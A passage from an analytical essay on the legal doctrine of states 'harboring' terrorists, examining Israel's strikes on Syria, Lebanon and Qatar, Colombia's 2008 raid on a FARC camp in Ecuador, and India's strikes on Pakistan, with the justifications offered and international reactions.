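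The United States repeated the accusation and did not condemn the strike. John Negroponte, who had signed the American letter of October 2001, said that Syria was on "the wrong side" of the war on terrorism and had to stop harboring terrorist groups, according to the United Nations' *Syria Asks Council to Condemn Attack*. Bush had announced the doctrine himself and could hardly object to an ally using the same reasoning. He said that Israel "must not feel constrained" in defending itself. He warned Sharon against escalation, but he also said, "We would be doing the same thing in this country."

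Murhaf Jouejati, a professor at George Washington University, told RFE/RL that Israel wanted exactly this sympathy. He argued that Israel was presenting its war as part of America's in the hope of being free to act as it liked in the Middle East. He thought the comparison was false, because the Taliban had sheltered al-Qaeda, whereas Syria was helping the CIA against it.

The Security Council did not adopt Syria's draft resolution condemning the strike, so Israel escaped formal censure. The Middle East Intelligence Bulletin reports that a majority of members, including France and Germany, would have supported the resolution if it had also briefly condemned the Haifa bombing, but Syria refused. The strike does not seem to have changed Syria's policy. Nearly three years later John Bolton, by then the American ambassador to the UN, was still calling on Syria to arrest a Hamas leader who lived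 there, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Escalating Crisis Between Israel, Lebanon* (2006).

### Lebanon's responsibility for Hezbollah in 2006

Bolton spoke two days into a new war. On the morning of 12 July 2006, fighters from Hezbollah, a Lebanese movement that Iran funds and arms, fired rockets at Israeli positions. They also crossed the Blue Line, which the UN had drawn to mark Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in 2000. They killed three Israeli soldiers and took two others back into Lebanon. More Israeli soldiers died trying to rescue them.

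Gillerman (2006), in *Identical letters dated 12 July 2006 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, told the Council that the government of Lebanon, from whose territory the attack had come, was responsible for this "belligerent act of war". He also blamed Iran and Syria for supporting the attackers. He did not accuse the Lebanese government of ordering the raid or helping with it, but complained that its "ineptitude and inaction" had left it without jurisdiction over its own territory for many years. Most of this describes a host that is unable, under the "unwilling or unable" test. But Gillerman held Lebanon responsible for the attack itself, which many lawyers would do only if Lebanon had controlled Hezbollah.

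Prime Minister Ehud Olmert went further and called the raid an act of war by a sovereign nation rather than terrorism, according to Katz and Keinon's *Olmert* (2006), which also notes that Hezbollah had a minister in the Lebanese government. The Israeli cabinet's statement, reproduced in Daily Alert's *Responding to the Hizballah Attack* (2006), blamed both "those who perpetrate terrorism and those who give it shelter". Bush had similarly paired terrorists with those who harbor them in September 2001. The ministers demanded that Lebanon return the soldiers and carry out Resolution 1559, the Security Council's 2004 call for all militias in Lebanon to disband. But when they announced military action, they named Hezbollah as the target.

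Israel's position had considerable merit. It had left southern Lebanon six years earlier, Hezbollah had moved in with a large rocket arsenal, and the Security Council had asked Lebanon to take control of the area. It is fair to question whether a government can disclaim attacks by a party's private army when it has given that party a cabinet seat and left the army on the border.

On the day of Hezbollah's raid, Lebanon's government said that it had not known about the attack, was not responsible for it and did not endorse it. That afternoon it asked the UN peacekeepers in the south to broker a ceasefire, and Israel replied that it would agree only if it got its captured soldiers back. Lebanon could not easily meet that condition, because Hezbollah was holding them. Disarming Hezbollah would have been harder still, and trying to do so by force could have restarted the civil war that ended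 in 1990.

### How far Israel treated the Lebanese state as a target

Israel's operations were as ambiguous as its accusations. Kober's *The Israel defense forces in the Second Lebanon War* (2008) recounts that Dan Halutz, the head of the armed forces, recommended hitting infrastructure across Lebanon, but that Israel refrained because Lebanon's pro-Western government was one of the main achievements of the American effort to spread democracy in the region. DefenceTalk, citing the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, reports that Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice told Israel not to undermine Lebanon's prime minister, Fouad Siniora, which Israel took to mean that it should spare infrastructure.

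In practice Israel destroyed a good deal of Lebanon's infrastructure. Within two days it had imposed an air and sea blockade and bombed Beirut's airport, its fuel depots, two air bases and many roads and bridges. Some of these attacks had a military purpose. The UN's head of peacekeeping, Jean-Marie Guéhenno, told the Council that Israel had hit roads and bridges in the south to stop Hezbollah from moving the captured soldiers.

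Other attacks are harder to explain that way. Lebanon's UN mission, in *Identical letters dated 18 July 2006 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2006), reported a strike on a Lebanese army barracks that killed 15 soldiers, although the army was not fighting alongside Hezbollah. Amnesty International concluded that the destruction of public works, power systems, homes and industry was probably deliberate, citing Halutz's warning of 13 July that "nothing is safe" in Lebanon.

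Kober's statement that Israel refrained from hitting infrastructure is therefore too strong, though Israel seems to have held back from attacking the government itself. Naharnet's *Israeli Defense Official* quotes a senior Israeli defense official who later called it "a mistake not to attack Lebanese government targets" and promised that Israel would do so in a future war. He was proposing to move from the "unwilling or unable" test to something much closer to the harboring doctrine.

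### Self-defense and proportion

Far more governments accepted Israel's right to respond in 2006 than in 2003, probably because the facts were much clearer. The attackers had come directly from the host state's territory, and Hezbollah did not hide its role. At the Council's meeting on 14 July, France said that Israel had the right to defend itself when attacked, "and it had been attacked". Britain, Japan, Denmark, Argentina, Peru, Slovakia and Greece also recognized a right of self-defense.

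Many of these governments objected to the scale of the response. France, Argentina, Russia and China called it disproportionate. Denmark singled out the attack on Beirut's airport and the blockade, and Japan asked Israel not to target civilian areas and infrastructure. Ghana considered the bombardment unacceptable and pointed out that Lebanon faced well-known difficulties in disbanding the militia. The United States did not criticize Israel's response at the meeting. Bolton said the world had to hold Syria and Iran accountable, and expressed concern for Lebanon's "fragile democracy".

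Several members told Lebanon to take control of its south, but they did not endorse Israel's view that Lebanon was responsible for the raid. Denmark welcomed the Lebanese government's decision to distance itself from Hezbollah. France warned that the bombing threatened to undo Lebanon's efforts to restore state authority throughout its territory. This is a serious practical objection to harboring claims against weak hosts, because Israel was demanding that the Lebanese state assert itself against Hezbollah while cutting Lebanon's roads and killing Lebanese soldiers.

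A commission that reported to the UN Human Rights Council later found that Israel had used excessive, indiscriminate and disproportionate force. It also described a policy of treating all Lebanese as potential enemies, which it considered a form of collective punishment. Israel's representative replied that the commission had ignored Lebanon's obligations to disarm Hezbollah and prevent hostile acts from its territory, according to UN News' *Lebanon*. He had a point about Lebanon's duties, but a host state's failure to meet them does not remove the limits on how an attacked state may respond.

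The war ended in mid-August under Resolution 1701. Israel had not recovered its soldiers or destroyed Hezbollah's arsenal. Sofer reports in *Olmert* that the prime minister told his cabinet Hezbollah would no longer be a "state-within-a-state", and that Israel would deal with the Lebanese government instead. But Hezbollah rearmed and grew much stronger over the following years.

### Claims about Lebanon since 2024

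Israel and Hezbollah fought another large war in the autumn of 2024. The November 2024 ceasefire gave Israel a new argument, because Lebanon agreed to prevent Hezbollah and other armed groups from operating against Israel. Both countries kept their right of self-defense. Israel continued to strike Lebanon after the ceasefire began, arguing that Hezbollah was violating the terms and rebuilding its forces.

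In August 2025 the Lebanese cabinet told the army to draw up a plan for disarming Hezbollah. That November, Israel's defense minister, Israel Katz, nonetheless accused Lebanon's president of acting too slowly, whereas in 2006 Israel had blamed Lebanon for doing nothing.

This newer claim is stronger in one respect, since Israel can point to a specific promise as well as a general duty. It is also easier to apply too broadly, because a government can always say another is moving too slowly, and Israel was deciding for itself how much delay justified an air strike.

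### The Doha strike

On 8 September 2025 gunmen killed six people at a bus stop in Jerusalem, and Hamas claimed responsibility. The next afternoon Israel bombed a residential complex in Doha, Qatar, where Hamas's leaders had reportedly gathered to discuss an American proposal for a ceasefire in Gaza and the release of Israeli hostages. The leaders survived. Hamas said the strike killed its chief negotiator's son, the negotiator's office manager and three others connected with the group, according to the United Nations' *Israeli Strikes in Qatar Risk ‘New and Perilous Chapter’ in Middle East*. The strike also killed a member of Qatar's security forces.

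Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu defended the strike the next day, on the eve of the September 11 anniversary. He compared Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 with the attacks of 2001, The Jerusalem Post reported. He said the United States had hunted down those responsible, and the Security Council had adopted a resolution saying that governments cannot harbor terrorists. "Yesterday, we acted along those lines," he said. He accused Qatar of giving Hamas money, a safe haven and "sumptuous villas" for its chiefs. He told Qatar and every other nation that harbors terrorists to expel them or bring them to justice, "because if you don't, we will".

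Netanyahu copied the American doctrine far more openly than Putin had in 2002 or Pazner in 2003. He named the American response to September 11 as his model and, like Bush, addressed his warning to all nations.

Israel's ambassador made the legal case to the Council that week, arguing that Resolution 1373 forbids any state to harbor terrorists, fund them or give them safe haven. He said that when American forces killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, people asked why someone had sheltered him, not why the United States had targeted a terrorist on foreign soil. He also mentioned French strikes in Mali, Chad, Burkina Faso and Mauritania, and British strikes in Iraq and Syria, and asked why the Council was singling Israel out.

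The harboring case against Qatar was in some ways stronger than the one against Lebanon. Qatar had full control of its territory, knew exactly where Hamas's leaders were and could have arrested them at any time, so nobody could argue that it was unable to act. The text of Resolution 1373 contains no exception for states that shelter members of a terrorist group in order to negotiate with them. The bin Laden raid was also a precedent for entering a country without its consent to attack one group's leader. In Israel's view, Hamas's leaders were prolonging the war from the safety of a rich city while hostages and people in Gaza suffered.

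The other precedents were weaker. France fought in the Sahel with the consent of the governments there, and Britain struck targets in Iraq with Iraq's consent. Only the British strikes in Syria resembled Israel's, and Syria had lost control of much of its territory when they took place.

The timing of Netanyahu's demand was also a problem. Bush gave the Taliban his demands 17 days before attacking, whereas Netanyahu issued this ultimatum the day after the bombs fell, although Qatar was a functioning state with which Israel was in regular contact. If the aim was to get Hamas's leaders expelled or tried, setting a deadline would have been the obvious first step. Netanyahu also justified the strike as going after the "masterminds" of an attack almost two years old, which sounds more like punishment than defense. Sierra Leone's delegate objected at the Council that "international law does not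 recognize revenge". Israel could reply that its war with Hamas was continuing and that the group had claimed a deadly attack the day before the strike.

### Can a mediator be harboring?

Qatar did not deny that Hamas's leaders lived in Doha. According to *Prime Minister to UN Security Council* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani told the Council that the state had set aside the compound for negotiating delegations, and that everyone involved in the mediation knew who lived there. Diplomats and journalists had visited Hamas's negotiators at the address, and Israeli officials had come to Qatar for talks days before the strike. Mediation by Qatar, Egypt and the United States had by then secured the release of 148 hostages.

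Al Thani's best argument was about the Taliban, the original target of the harboring doctrine. The Taliban had kept a political office in Doha, where American officials negotiated with them while the two sides were still at war. Those talks led to the 2020 agreement on ending the war in Afghanistan. "The United States has never targeted the negotiators," he said. Netanyahu had invoked American policy after September 11, and Al Thani was pointing out that this policy had come to include using Qatar to host an enemy's negotiators, which Israel now called harboring.

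The bin Laden comparison looks weaker because Israel was negotiating with Hamas through Qatar and benefited from the arrangement whenever a hostage came home. The United States was not using Pakistan, where bin Laden was hiding, to negotiate with him.

Legal scholars Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh examine the dispute in *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike*, an essay for the law blog Opinio Juris. They find it hard to call Qatar unable and consider unwillingness the more difficult question. They note that no public evidence shows Qatar taking part in operations against Israel. They argue that if mediation can count as evidence of unwillingness, it becomes hard to distinguish diplomatic contact with a group from operational support for it, and states may become less willing to mediate. Even lawyers who take a flexible view of self-defense, they add, generally expect an attacking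 state to engage seriously with the host state first.

Israel's side of the argument deserves more weight than the essay gives it. Some leaders may well both negotiate and approve attacks, and if hosting talks were always a complete defense, a government could protect any commander by calling him a negotiator. Israel's ambassador made a version of this point when he said that the Hamas leaders were "not legitimate politicians, diplomats or representatives".

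Whether a state is harboring a group should depend on what it allows the group to do there. A host gives operational support if it lets its guests train recruits, move weapons or send orders to cells, even while talks are going on, but not if, with the other side's knowledge, it only gives a delegation somewhere to live and meet. By that test, Israel's 2003 accusations against Syria, if true, described harboring. In Qatar's case, the villas alone would not be enough, but the charge that it financed Hamas might qualify as harboring if there were evidence about what the money was for.

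Israel's targets changed more than its accusations between its strikes on Syria and Doha. In 2003, Gillerman had already complained that Islamic Jihad's leader operated freely in Damascus, and two days after that year's strike on Syria the Israeli military published a map of leaders' homes and offices in the city. But Israel bombed a training camp. A senior military source told an Israeli newspaper at the time that "every location where Palestinian terrorists train is a legitimate target". In Doha, Israel bombed a location where Hamas leaders were meeting to answer a ceasefire proposal.

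### The American reaction

Two days after the Doha strike, the UN Security Council (2025) issued a press statement condemning the strikes on "the territory of a key mediator" and supporting Qatar's sovereignty. All fifteen members have to agree to such a statement, so the United States had accepted it. The members did not name Israel, mention Article 51 or address whether a mediator can be guilty of harboring, and press statements are not legally binding. Still, the Council had issued no comparable statement after Israel's strike on Ain es Saheb, when Washington would not support a condemnation.

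At the Council's meeting, the American delegate said that unilateral bombing inside Qatar did not advance Israel's goals or America's, though she called eliminating Hamas "a worthy goal". This was much less supportive than Bush's reaction in 2003. On 29 September, while visiting the White House, Netanyahu phoned Al Thani. According to the American account, he expressed regret for the death of the Qatari serviceman and for violating Qatar's sovereignty, and said that Israel would not carry out such an attack again. President Donald Trump signed an executive order under which the United States would treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own peace and security. In October, Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire that Qatar had helped to mediate.

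Within three weeks, Netanyahu had dropped his threat against Qatar, although Qatar had neither expelled Hamas's leaders nor put them on trial. The legal merits do not easily explain this, because they had not changed. Qatar was an important American partner and hosted a large American air base, while Syria in 2003 was on Washington's list of state sponsors of terrorism. In 2006 the United States wanted to protect Lebanon's government, and Israel at least partly held back from attacking it. In all three cases, Israel's freedom to act depended heavily on how Washington regarded the host.

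## Colombia's 2008 raid into Ecuador

Shortly after midnight on 1 March 2008, Colombian aircraft bombed a guerrilla camp just inside Ecuador and killed Raúl Reyes, the second-highest commander of the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC). Colombia had complained to Ecuador about the FARC for years, but it attacked without an ultimatum or a warning, so it had to justify the raid afterward. Its first account was discredited within days. By the end of the week, President Álvaro Uribe had apologized and promised never to repeat the raid.

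### The bombing and the landing

The FARC, a Marxist group founded in 1964, had about 10,000 fighters and raised money through cocaine and kidnapping, according to MercoPress' *OAS resolution eases tension between Colombia and Ecuador* (2008). Reyes's camp was at Angostura, a remote stretch of jungle 1,800 meters from the border. The Organization of American States (OAS), to which both countries belong, sent a commission there nine days after the raid, and its report, *Informe de la Comisión de la OEA que visitó Ecuador y Colombia* (2008), sets out each government's version of events.

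Colombia told the commission that it had planned to bomb a camp on its own side of the border, where it expected Reyes to spend the night. At 10:30 p.m. an informant reported that he was in Ecuador instead, and Colombian commanders decided to hit both camps. The bombs fell on Angostura less than two hours later. Ecuador's government found this suspiciously quick, and doubted that an informant alone could have made such precise bombing possible.

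The two governments agreed that Colombia had dropped ten bombs but disagreed about where the planes had been. Colombia said that eight aircraft had released them from Colombian airspace. Ecuador's air force concluded from evidence at the site that some of the planes had been flying north when they bombed the camp, which would put them well inside Ecuador. Nobody disputed that Colombian soldiers and police then landed by helicopter to recover Reyes's body and flew out with two bodies and the camp's computers. Colombia said they also fought some of the survivors.

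Counts of the dead differ. Ecuadorian officials found 22 bodies and three wounded women that afternoon, and the commission added the two bodies Colombia had taken, for a total of 24. On 7 March searchers found another man buried near the camp, who had probably died days before the raid. *War Without Borders* (Marcella, 2008), by a former US Army War College professor, lists 25 dead, Reyes and 24 others, which may include this man or the one Colombian soldier who died. The Los Angeles Times' *Colombia crisis appears to be easing* reported that Reyes and 16 others died, which matches the 17 dead that Uribe first reported to Ecuador. The dead included four Mexicans and an Ecuadorian.

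Some of the dead had gunshot wounds, and Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, asked whether Colombian soldiers had shot people in the back at close range. The commission did not settle the question. One survivor told it that she had heard shots and shouting after the soldiers arrived, but also that they had treated her wounds.

### Sixteen alerts and no ultimatum

Ecuador had reason to know that the FARC was in its territory. Colombia's intelligence service had alerted it 16 times, most recently in November 2007, and had given it the locations of 25 alleged FARC bases, according to a report in the Bogotá newspaper El Tiempo that Marcella cites. In January 2006 Colombian planes had entered Ecuador's airspace in pursuit of a column thought to include Reyes, and Ecuador had recalled its ambassador in protest. The head of Colombia's police said that the 2008 raid was the fifth attempt to strike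 Reyes.

When a Colombian magazine asked Defense Minister Juan Manuel Santos why he had not sought Ecuador's help, he answered, "Because we didn't trust Ecuador." American officials later gave much the same reason for not warning Pakistan about the bin Laden raid. Distrust is a fair reason for keeping a raid secret on the night, but it does not explain why Colombia had never told Ecuador, in the months before, that it would use force if Ecuador left the camps alone. An alert about a camp asked for help without threatening force, so Ecuador had no particular reason to expect an attack if it gave another evasive answer.

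It is hard to say whether Ecuador was unable or unwilling to act, but it was probably some of both. Its army had one helicopter for moving troops to the border and had last patrolled near Angostura a year earlier. Ecuadorian officials said they kept 11,000 soldiers and police on the border and had dismantled 170 FARC camps. Ecuador had captured Simón Trinidad, a senior FARC leader, in 2004.

The FARC camp at Angostura had two generators, a satellite dish and a chicken coop, and Ecuador's defense minister later admitted that "we knew that Reyes was in Ecuador frequently". Ecuador professed neutrality in Colombia's war and refused to call the FARC terrorists. Marcella is much more sympathetic to Colombia than to Correa, but still partly blames Ecuador's weakness on the United States, which in 2006 turned down Ecuador's request to buy transport aircraft, boats and other equipment.

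### From hot pursuit to self-defense to harboring

Colombia first explained the raid as hot pursuit, the idea that forces already fighting a group may follow it across a border. Early that morning, Colombian officers told their Ecuadorian counterparts that the fighting had taken place in Colombia. Uribe then told Correa by phone that it had begun there and spilled into Ecuador as his troops pursued the group. This version would have made the incursion look like an accident of battle, as in 2006.

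The first visit to the site contradicted Colombia's initial account. Ecuadorian troops, delayed by wrong coordinates from Colombia, reached the camp at about 1 p.m. and found bomb craters and bodies in underwear. Correa said that the guerrillas had been asleep, and that Uribe had either been deceived by his commanders or lied. Colombia abandoned the story ten days later, when it told the OAS commission about the informant and the plan to bomb two camps. Vieira (2008) reported in *COLOMBIA-ECUADOR* that the government had modified its initial version.

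Colombia's foreign ministry gave the second explanation on 2 March, saying in a communiqué that Colombia had acted in self-defense and had not violated sovereignty. *Colombia's Use of Force in Ecuador Against a Terrorist Organization*, Tatiana Waisberg's analysis for the American Society of International Law, quotes the communiqué. The news agency IPS reported that Ecuador's foreign minister, María Isabel Salvador, called this explanation a lie too, because the guerrillas had been sleeping.

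Her objection defeats the pursuit argument but not the self-defense claim. In his comment on the Opinio Juris post, Milanovic asked what Colombia should do about rebels who attacked day after day from Ecuadorian soil, and whether it had to leave them in peace each night. He thought Colombia was making a fairly traditional argument about an imminent or continuing attack, not the preventive argument of Bush's 2002 strategy. His defense depends on how often the FARC attacked from Ecuador. Uribe claimed about 40 incursions in five years, which is a serious and recurring problem but far from daily.

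Colombia's third explanation was that its neighbors were sheltering the FARC. The Colombian Foreign Ministry's *press release 5* expressed concern about agreements that "may exist" between the FARC and the governments of Ecuador and Venezuela, and said that these would breach the international ban on sheltering terrorists. At the OAS on 4 March, Colombia's ambassador, Camilo Ospina, repeated an apology for entering Ecuador and then accused both countries of cooperating with the FARC. He cited Resolution 1373 and said that since they had been brave enough to expel Colombia's ambassadors, he hoped they would show "similar valor" in expelling terrorists. Three days later on CNN, Santos also asked Ecuador's forgiveness and immediately accused it of tolerating the guerrillas, according to the Ecuadorian diplomat Troya Suárez in *Refutaciones a tres argumentaciones colombianas sobre la incursión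 en territorio ecuatoriano*.

Troya Suárez replies that Colombia had let the FARC control the Colombian side of the border for decades, so it could not blame Ecuador for failing to control the other side. Shevardnadze had made a similar argument against Russia in 2002. The argument is a good answer to Colombia's indignation, but Ecuador still had its own duty to deny terrorists a safe haven. Troya Suárez is more convincing when he argues that no treaty obliged Ecuador to join Colombia's military campaign. A state can close camps on its territory without becoming another state's ally in a civil war.

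The order of these explanations weakened all of them. Colombia said that it had not violated Ecuador's sovereignty, then apologized for doing so, and claimed that Ecuador was harboring the group only after the raid drew criticism. Uribe would have had a much better case, with the same facts, if he had publicly accused Ecuador of harboring Reyes in February, before the raid.

### Alvarez's three rules

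The raid was an early test of José Alvarez's 2003 prediction that the world's acceptance of the Afghan war might produce new rules on force. Opinio Juris quotes three of these possible rules. The first would make a state that harbors terrorists a lawful target. The second would allow terrorist violence by a private group to count as an armed attack, at least on the scale of September 11. Under the third, a victim would not lose the right to respond just because the next attack was secret and unpredictable.

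The post argued that Colombia would need something like these rules if Ecuador's version of the facts was right, and raised the question of whether Colombia would invoke them. The rule on unpredictable attacks would have helped most, since it covers bombing people in their sleep when nobody knows when they will next attack. The rule on what counts as an armed attack fits less well. The FARC had killed many people over four decades, including 119 in a single massacre at Bojayá in 2002, but it had done nothing comparable to September 11, and most of its violence came from inside Colombia. The harboring rule would have let Colombia attack the Ecuadorian state. Colombia accused Ecuador of harboring the FARC but never claimed the right to use force that Alvarez attached to that accusation.

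### The FARC computers

Colombia said its forces had recovered three computers, three USB sticks and three hard drives from the camp. Marcella writes that the files survived the bombing because they were in a steel safe. The files soon became the main evidence for the harboring claim.

The most serious charges concerned Venezuela. Colombian police said the files showed that its president, Hugo Chávez, had given the FARC $300 million, although Marcella says only that he may have offered up to that amount. Marcella adds that the files also pointed to Venezuela giving the FARC weapons and sanctuary. The files were less damaging to Ecuador. They showed that Gustavo Larrea, Correa's security minister, had been in contact with Reyes, and they indicated that the FARC had sent $100,000 to Correa's election campaign. Correa vehemently denied the donation. He had approved Larrea's contacts, which were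 meant to free hostages, and foreign leaders including the French president were also trying to free them.

Venezuela called the revelations "inventions". At Colombia's request, Interpol, the international police organization, sent experts to examine the equipment, which Colombia had held since 1 March. According to Marcella, Interpol declared the files authentic in May. That answers the accusation that Colombia had made them up, but it can't show that everything the guerrillas wrote was true. A FARC commander might exaggerate a promise of money, or record a payment that never arrived.

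Colombia seized the files in the raid, so they also could not show what it knew when it attacked. Santos said that Colombia had known of some cooperation between the FARC and Venezuela but had not realized how close it was. If a state may attack first and look for proof of harboring afterward, having to allege harboring does not limit when it may attack.

The files were much more damning for Venezuela than for Ecuador, but Colombia did not threaten to strike Venezuela. Uribe instead announced that he would take Chávez to the International Criminal Court, and he dropped that plan a few days later. Colombia had bombed Ecuador because Reyes was there and the risk seemed bearable, not because Ecuador was the guiltier host.

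### The region's response

Ecuador broke off relations on 2 March and complained to the UN Security Council the next day (Permanent Mission of Ecuador to the United Nations, *Letter dated 3 March 2008 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.*, 2008). Venezuela and Nicaragua also cut ties with Colombia. Chávez ordered ten battalions and tanks to the Colombian border and closed it to most trade, and Ecuador sent troops to its own border. Uribe said he would not send troops. Marcella writes that the Venezuelan army was in such poor condition that few of its units arrived.

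Most of the argument took place at the OAS, whose Permanent Council met on 4 and 5 March. Ecuador wanted a condemnation. The United States refused to join any text that condemned Colombia, according to a confidential State Department cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008). Argentina's ambassador warned the Council against Colombia's "dangerous arguments". He was much quieter the next day, after the US embassy in Buenos Aires had asked his government to restrain him.

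The result was a compromise that Colombia and Ecuador negotiated themselves. In the OAS's *CP/RES. 930 (1632/08)* (2008), the Council called the raid a violation of Ecuador's sovereignty and of "principles of international law", but did not condemn it. The members agreed to send the commission and to convene their foreign ministers on 17 March. The United States let the resolution pass, but stated for the record that the finding was "highly fact specific" and that the US had reached no independent judgment. According to the cable, however, American diplomats had privately told the Colombians that Washington did not consider the raid a violation of international law.

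The presidents eased tensions faster than the diplomats did. Uribe, Correa and Chávez shook hands on 7 March at a meeting in Santo Domingo of the Rio Group, a forum of Latin American governments. Uribe argued there that a people's right not to be attacked was a form of sovereignty more important than territory. He did not persuade the others, and their declaration rejected the violation of Ecuador's territory. It also noted his "full apology" and his pledge that it would not happen again "under any circumstances". In return, they promised to counter threats from irregular groups.

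The OAS foreign ministers met on 17 March and argued for 14 hours before announcing that they "reject" the incursion, which fell short of condemning it. They too promised to combat irregular groups. Vieira reports that the United States refused to approve the point rejecting the raid. A few days earlier, Colombia's foreign minister had told the American ambassador that he hoped for an OAS mechanism to assess and warn of terrorist groups' movements across borders, according to a cable published by the Colombian magazine Semana. Such a mechanism might have made the raid unnecessary.

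### Why Article 21 left less room

Colombia might have done better under the UN Charter alone. Article 21 of the OAS Charter declares a state's territory "inviolable" and forbids military occupation or "other measures of force", even temporarily and "on any grounds whatever". The OAS commission traced the idea to an 1890 resolution against conquest and a 1933 convention with very similar wording. Latin American governments had long experience of stronger states justifying sending in troops, and they wrote the rule to apply whatever the justification.

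The best legal defense of the raid relies on the wording of the UN Charter, which prohibits force against a state's "territorial integrity or political independence". In *Colombia, las FARC y la legítima defensa*, Torrijos Rivera (2009) argues that Colombia did not breach this rule because it had no wish to occupy Ecuador or change its government. Many lawyers would reject this reading, but it is arguable. The same defense fails under Article 21 of the OAS Charter, which covers a raid of a few hours as plainly as an annexation.

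Colombia's remaining possible justification was self-defense, which the OAS Charter allows, in accordance with existing treaties, in the article after Article 21. But the Council quoted Article 21 and did not mention self-defense. In an analysis for ASIL, Waisberg concludes that the Council's statement rules out any right to defend oneself against terrorists on another state's territory without that state's consent. She notes the tension with American policy and with the UN Security Council's willingness, after September 11, to accept that terrorist violence can trigger self-defense. The OAS had also recognized a right of self-defense on 21 September 2001, after the attacks on the United States. The members could have been applying a stricter rule to Colombia, but they may simply have had no reason to discuss a defense that Colombia had left out of the text.

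### What the United States did

Ecuadorians suspected American involvement from the start. Their air force said Colombia lacked the technology to deliver such bombs, and members of the assembly then drafting Ecuador's new constitution alleged that the United States had passed on information from its coastal base at Manta, according to another cable published by Scoop. On 3 March Tom Casey, a State Department spokesman, said he was not aware of any American role or advance notice. Two days later Robert Gates, the US defense secretary, applauded the strike but would not say whether American intelligence had helped.

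Years later, The Washington Post reported that the United States had helped with the raid. CEPR, a Washington research group critical of US policy in the region, quotes the newspaper's account. The CIA controlled the bombs' guidance system, which needed an American encryption key, and had given "tacit approval" for the strike. American lawyers regarded the raid as self-defense under the "unwilling or unable" test.

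The account relies on what officials told the newspaper, but it fits the physical evidence, and Colombia had told the OAS that some of the bombs were GPS-guided. CEPR concludes that the State Department fed the public "blatantly false information". The information was false in substance, though Casey may not have known about a covert program. The revelation also means that Washington had helped carry out the raid it defended at the OAS.

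### The slow repair

In April Correa warned the FARC that he would treat its incursions as an act of war, and announced the purchase of 24 combat aircraft and a radar system for the border. These measures partly met Colombia's wish for Ecuador to take the border more seriously, but the radar and aircraft are also useful against Colombian planes.

Relations took much longer to recover. The two countries announced a plan in June to resume them, but Ecuador then suspended it, so ASIL's statement that relations resumed after Colombia's apology was premature. The two governments restored full relations in late 2010, after Santos had succeeded Uribe as Colombia's president. This was sooner than Torrijos Rivera had predicted a year after the raid, when he expected the rift to last as long as Correa held office.

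Torrijos Rivera argues that the raid was still worth it because it showed the FARC that the border did not guarantee their safety, and because Brazil and Peru cooperated more with Colombia afterward. The first claim is plausible, but Colombia's forces were already weakening the FARC at home, so the raid's own effect is hard to isolate. Colombia also had to promise publicly never to do it again.

### Did Colombia copy the doctrine?

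There is little sign that the American example led Colombia to attack. Colombia had chased Reyes into Ecuadorian airspace before, it wanted to kill him specifically, and its forces left within hours without targeting the Ecuadorian state. These facts also make it hard to call the self-defense claim a pretext for some other aim. American help with bombs made the raid possible, or at least more accurate, but that help doesn't show that Colombia borrowed its justification from the United States.

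The evidence that Colombia borrowed the doctrine's language is mixed. Ospina made a harboring claim when he cited Resolution 1373 and told Ecuador to expel terrorists. He also had language closer to Bush's formula available, because after a bombing in Bogotá in February 2003 the OAS had declared those "aiding, supporting, or harboring" the perpetrators "equally complicit", according to ASIL. But no Colombian official is on record as naming Afghanistan as a precedent or claiming a right to treat Ecuador like the FARC. Torrijos Rivera, a professor in Bogotá, made the comparison with the Bush doctrine a year later, speaking for himself.

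The best evidence is from 5 March, when American diplomats saw the draft OAS resolution and urged Colombia to cite self-defense. According to Scoop's cable, the Colombians declined. They said Uribe had already apologized, and they were reluctant to reopen a text that spared them a condemnation. They also feared that invoking self-defense could help the FARC gain the status of a belligerent, a recognized party to a war, for which Chávez had been campaigning. Colombia preferred to treat the FARC as criminals, which would have been hard to reconcile with a claim to be defending itself against an armed attack. It used the harboring accusation when its neighbors pressed it, but it would not put the American legal argument in writing.

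## Claims and counterclaims among India, Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan

Ecuador responded to Colombia's raid by protesting and breaking off relations, but Pakistan has gone further by making the harboring claim against other states. For years it objected when the United States and India attacked militants on its soil. Since 2022 it has bombed militants in Afghanistan, and in January 2024 it bombed militants in Iran. India, which struck Pakistan in 2016, 2019 and 2025, now condemns Pakistan's strikes on Afghanistan as violations of sovereignty.

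### India's strikes on Pakistan

India's complaints mostly concern Kashmir, which India and Pakistan have both claimed since 1947. A military boundary, the Line of Control, divides the region between them. On 18 September 2016 militants attacked Uri, on the Indian side. Less than two weeks later Lieutenant General Ranbir Singh, the Indian army's head of operations, announced "surgical strikes" across the line. He called the Uri attack part of a growing pattern of infiltration, according to narendramodi.in's *Statement by Indian Army DGMO Lt Gen Ranbir Singh* (2016). Aviation & Defence Universe's *Press statement DGMO Indian Army surgical strikes* quotes him as saying the army had hit several "launch pads", where teams were waiting to cross, "to pre-empt infiltration by terrorists". He said the operation was over and India had no plans to continue it.

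This claim was limited because India regards the Pakistani side of Kashmir as its own territory and Singh announced no action against Pakistan's government. India also relied on Pakistan's 2004 promise not to let terrorists use its territory, according to an analysis in South Asian Voices, a journal linked to the Stimson Center, a Washington research organization.

India went further in 2019. On 14 February a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. India blamed Jaish-e-Mohammad, a Pakistan-based group on the UN's terrorism list, and on 26 February Indian aircraft bombed Balakot, in a part of Pakistan that India does not claim. Foreign Secretary Vijay Gokhale said that India had repeatedly told Pakistan where the training camps were and that Pakistan denied they existed. He said the group was preparing more suicide attacks and that "a preemptive strike became absolutely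 necessary" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, *Statement by Foreign Secretary on 26 February 2019*, 2019).

Gokhale justified striking inside Pakistan by accusing it of harboring JeM, and he justified the timing by claiming that the danger was imminent. HuffPost India's *India struck biggest JeM training camp in Balakot* reported that he also called the bombing a "non-military pre-emptive action", meaning that India had aimed at the group and not at Pakistan's armed forces. Pakistan still shot down at least one Indian aircraft the next day.

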